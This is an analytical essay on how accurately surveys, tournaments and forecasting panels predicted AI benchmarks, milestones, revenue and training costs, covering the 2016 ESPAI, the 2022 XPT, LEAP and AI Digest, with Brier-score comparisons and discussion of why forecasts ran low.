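Analysts can extend the Brier score to forecasts of amounts, such as a training run's cost, by scoring the whole cumulative distribution. For every possible amount, they take the forecast probability that the cost would be at or below it, compare that probability with what happened, and average the squared differences. Unlike a comparison with the median alone, this method penalizes a forecaster whose range was much too narrow.

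### The 2016 milestones

In the 2016 ESPAI, researchers forecast when AI would achieve 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing Python code. Levermore (2023), of Rethink Priorities, checked in February 2023 which of them AI had achieved. He counted ten, and estimated that the median forecasts implied about nine. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.21.

The survey counted a task as "feasible" when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to, so deciding which tasks qualified took judgement. Levermore could see only public results, so he compared those available after six and a half years with forecasts for five and a half. The count of ten is probably too low, and his 90% range for the true number was 7 to 15.

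His estimates also show that the close match between nine and ten came from two errors that cancelled out:

| Median chance within 5.5 years | Tasks | Expected successes | Actual successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 3.9 | 6 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 4.4 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The six successes in the second row included writing Python code, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions. The four failures in the third row were in three computer games and folding laundry. Levermore notes that AI advanced faster than researchers expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. The leading laboratories now mostly sell text and code, so researchers were too pessimistic about the abilities that later paid for larger training runs.

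Levermore then tested whether different dates would have scored better. The researchers' score would have been about 0.27 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long as they said, and 0.29 if they had expected each to come 1.5 times sooner. He takes this as mild support for their timing.

Levermore's evidence that researchers knew which tasks would come first is weaker than it looks. He rounded nearly every probability down to 10%, 50% or 90%. He then shuffled the forecasts among the tasks once and got a score of 0.31, much worse than the real forecasts' 0.21. But the average shuffle of the rounded forecasts scores 0.27, and about one in nine does at least as well as the real forecasts. Giving all 32 tasks the same 31% chance, the share that came true, would also have scored 0.21. As Levermore says, the rounding is unfair to the researchers, so they probably knew somewhat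 more than these scores suggest.

He left out the fixed-years answers because the first date they covered, ten years after the survey, had not yet arrived. That date came in 2026, so a second scoring could now cover both framings.

### The 2022 and 2023 milestones

Nobody appears to have scored the later rounds the same way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives two examples from the 2022 survey. Months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, researchers thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay and from answering easily searchable questions better than an expert.

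The second example is a fairly clear miss. The first is less certain, because Levermore judged in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, that AI had not reached the same milestone. If he was right, the 2022 respondents were wrong by less than the example suggests. But the definition of "feasible" makes their forecasts look worse, because it covers anything a laboratory could have done within a year. OpenAI was already training GPT-4 when the respondents answered, though they had no way of knowing how good it would be.

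There is even less evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for the 2023 milestones. The 13-year change in the HLMI date between the two rounds suggests that recent progress had surprised many researchers, but it does not measure how accurate their forecasts were.

### The 2022 tournament

The XPT has a much better record to examine. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of its 172 questions that had known outcomes by mid-2025. Four concerned tests of AI. On each, the institute gives the probability that participants had assigned to what happened:

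| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Experts did better on all four, although they were surprised too. The Brier score would understate the difference on the Olympiad. For a yes-or-no forecast, it is 0.95 for a probability of 2.3% and 0.84 for the experts' 8.6%, which is almost four times as high. Log loss separates the two forecasts more, at 3.8 and 2.5. The choice of score therefore matters when scoring forecasts of unlikely events, such as a very expensive training run.

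The superforecasters' early forecasts for MATH relied on outdated information. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that in the first stage of the tournament, their 95th percentile for the best score in 2024 was 55%. In July 2022, during that stage, Google's Minerva model raised the record from 7% to 50%. Experts did not make the same mistake, possibly because they had heard about Minerva in time. Some superforecasters later became more wary of underestimating progress. One cited an earlier contest of Steinhardt's, in which forecasters had predicted 12.7% for mid-2022 and the result was 50.3%.

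Across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. The experts' lead on AI did not extend to climate technology, where both groups expected too much:

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen from renewable power, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured from the air, million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

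The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better AI forecasts could therefore reflect enthusiasm for their own fields as much as superior knowledge, and four AI outcomes are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

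Each group's median forecast was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation, a large gain. Individuals failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The medians may have beaten the first but did not beat the second. Part of the reason is that many questions concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly, and a formula that assumes nothing unusual will happen does well on such questions. This weakens the result as support for extrapolating AI trends.

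The institute does not say in its summary whether the question about the most expensive training run was among the 38. It mentions "other AI progress indicators" without listing them, and its 9.7% and 24.6% averages cover only the four tests above. If the institute scored that question, the superforecasters must have done badly, because the likely cost was well above their 95th percentile.

### LEAP's record so far

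LEAP is too new for many of its questions to have resolved, but AI progress has already outpaced some of its forecasts. In late 2025, the median expert on the panel expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%, the Forecasting Research Institute reported.

A reader's comment on that report makes the jump look smaller. The set had only 15 hard problems, and the four best earlier models had solved one each, three different problems in all. GPT-5.2 solved five, which raised the record for a single model from one to five but the total for all models only from three to five. The median forecast of 14% for 2026 amounted to about two problems, which was too low by any count, but with so few problems, each one moves the score by almost seven percentage points.

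Something similar happened with METR's measure of the longest software task, in hours of a human expert's time, that AI completes with 80% reliability. In April and May 2026 the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Forecasting Research Institute data.

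These early results are a biased sample of the panel's forecasts. A forecast of the best score by 2030 can prove too low before then, but it can't prove too high until 2030 is over. So the forecasts that fail before their date are all underestimates, even if the panel is right on average.

In August and September 2025, LEAP panellists forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

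On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities, which work on a language for computer-checked proofs, certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

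If the organisers count these proofs, the median expert's squared gap will be 0.81 for 2027, 0.64 for 2030 and 0.16 for 2040, but they may not count them for 2027. Several panellists with low forecasts pointed out that the prize rules require a two-year wait after publication, which they thought made the earlier dates almost impossible. The published median therefore mixes answers from panellists who also considered the committee's timetable with answers from people who forecast only AI's ability.

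Delay only partly explains the low numbers. The typical expert also, in effect, expected Millennium problems to be solved at the past rate for five more years. Many panellists noted that mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prize began. At that rate, the chance that anyone solves another is about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. The panel's medians were 10% and 20%.

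The panellists with high forecasts relied on more specific evidence. Many cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company was close to solving one of the problems within a year and a half. Those with low forecasts dismissed such claims, and one cited the president of the institute that awards the prize, who had said AI was very far from contributing. Google DeepMind, which had a commercial interest, turned out to be more accurate about the timing than the independent expert, although a different company reached a solution first.

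Researchers in 2016 had expected an even longer wait. Their median forecast was a 10% chance by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2066 that machines would generate and prove theorems worthy of top journals. The new proofs make 2066 look decades too late, although they do not quite meet that description because people had posed both problems long ago.

Metaculus forecasts varied with the question. In Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, 225 people gave a 40% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) required the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, and the median date among 14 people was December 2033. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge describes guiding Claude's approach,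 so that proof might not meet the second question's requirement that the AI work independently.

### A year of forecasts by AI enthusiasts

Most of these panels contained many people who doubted that AI would advance quickly. The website AI Digest surveyed a very different group around the start of 2025. Its 421 forecasters came mainly from its newsletter and its followers on X, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

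| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
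| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

This group forecast benchmarks well but overestimated public concern more than threefold. It slightly overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores, partly because some forecasters expected scores to rise quickly to the top once they had started climbing. Forecasters could also react too strongly to news. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before OpenAI announced its o3 model, and about 10% above it afterwards.

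They did less well at predicting OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. Three of the ratings rose, and the median forecasts had put the chances of that at 60%, 65% and 30%. That gives a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time, though three related questions are a very small sample. A fourth question had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.

Respondents underestimated revenue more than anything else in the survey. Even those who expected AI to transform the world within five years predicted only about half the actual figure. Revenue was the only question about money, since the survey did not cover training compute or its cost. Respondents' 80% ranges contained the actual result 58% of the time, when well-calibrated ranges would have contained it about 80% of the time.

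### Why forecasts have been too low

The usual explanation for forecasts that were too low is that people are reluctant to extend exponential growth. This fits the tournament's forecast of training costs, in which participants predicted very little growth after years of rapid growth. It fits the AI Digest survey less well, because many of its forecasters expected exponential growth but chose too low a rate. They wrote that revenue would grow two- or threefold in a year, and it grew about 4.8-fold. People have also forecast too much growth, as the conference attendees of 2018 did when they expected compute to keep doubling every 3.5 months for a decade.

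Outdated data explains part of the error in the revenue forecasts that AI Digest collected. AI Digest had shown forecasters a revenue figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's sales from August 2024, but by December the true figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was about $16 billion, or 3.4 times the figure shown. Applying the same multiple to the correct figure gives about $22 billion, which would remove nearly half of the error on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI thinks the correct figure would have helped less, since two- or threefold growth from $6.4 billion reaches $19 billion at most. On either view, the rest of the error came from revenue growth that almost no one expected.

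Starting points were also wrong in the tournament's forecasts for MATH and for training costs, and in LEAP's forecast of investment. Organisers can easily fix this by checking the latest figures on the day a survey opens and letting people revise their answers when a figure changes, unless the latest figure is secret. One participant in the tournament had known GPT-4's exam results months before the public and, according to a comment on Steinhardt's post, declined to answer that question for this reason. Declining was honourable, but it kept the best information out of the forecast.

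Vague questions explain less of the underestimation. They make outcomes hard to judge, as with the history essay and the Millennium prize, but they should cause errors in both directions. They could cause systematic underestimates only where forecasters expected strict judges. A few AI Digest forecasters carelessly overestimated, predicting RE-Bench scores above 1.82, which is roughly the highest possible score.

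So few questions have been settled that there is reason to doubt a general bias exists. Three of the tournament's four AI tests measured the ability of language models, so one unexpected improvement could raise all three scores. Sarma and colleagues call the lack of settled forecasts a basic weakness of the field, and add that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years. Once that happens, nobody can repeat the question to see whether forecasters have learned.

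Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, looked for bias in forecasts on 69 settled questions from a contest that Open Philanthropy commissioned, and found none overall. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of new research papers. They slightly overestimated economic measures such as share prices, though this could be chance.

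There is strong evidence that forecasters underestimated benchmark progress between 2021 and 2025, and AI spending since ChatGPT's release. This evidence does not justify raising every AI forecast.

### From benchmark scores to budgets

Prieto's results suggest that how well forecasters predict benchmarks is a poor guide to how well they predict spending, because the same crowd erred in opposite directions on benchmarks and computing power. He acknowledges problems with his compute questions. Some concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and in some cases have no GPUs. Most questions closed before the boom that followed ChatGPT.

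The AI Digest survey shows the same pattern in newer data. People who were within a few points on FrontierMath and RE-Bench were wrong about revenue by a factor of two. Benchmark scores are easier to forecast for several reasons. They can't exceed 100%, which limits how wrong a forecast can be, while revenue and spending have no such ceiling. Laboratories publish benchmark scores soon after releasing a model, whereas outsiders have to estimate what a training run cost. Better scores also affect spending only if customers, investors and directors respond to them.

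Direct evidence on the accuracy of training-cost forecasts is scarce. One Metaculus question, *What will the most expensive AI training run be in the following years*, has a result of $178 million for its first year. The crowd's median forecast was $128 million, and its middle half ran from $60 million to $214 million. The result was 1.4 times the median, which makes the forecast respectable and far better than the superforecasters' in 2022. But according to Metaculus, only 17 people contributed, and they could revise their answers as new estimates came out. The result also depends on whose estimate the judges accepted and how that estimate measured cost.

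Accuracy on short-term questions may not show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. AI Digest's forecasters showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, as those who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later.

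Skill may still help over long periods, but a few years of mostly unrelated questions can't yet show whose long-term views are better. The next batch of XPT questions, due in 2030, includes American spending on computer research and development, which is closer to training budgets than anything the institute has reported on so far. The results will show whether the people who were accurate over two or three years were also accurate over eight.
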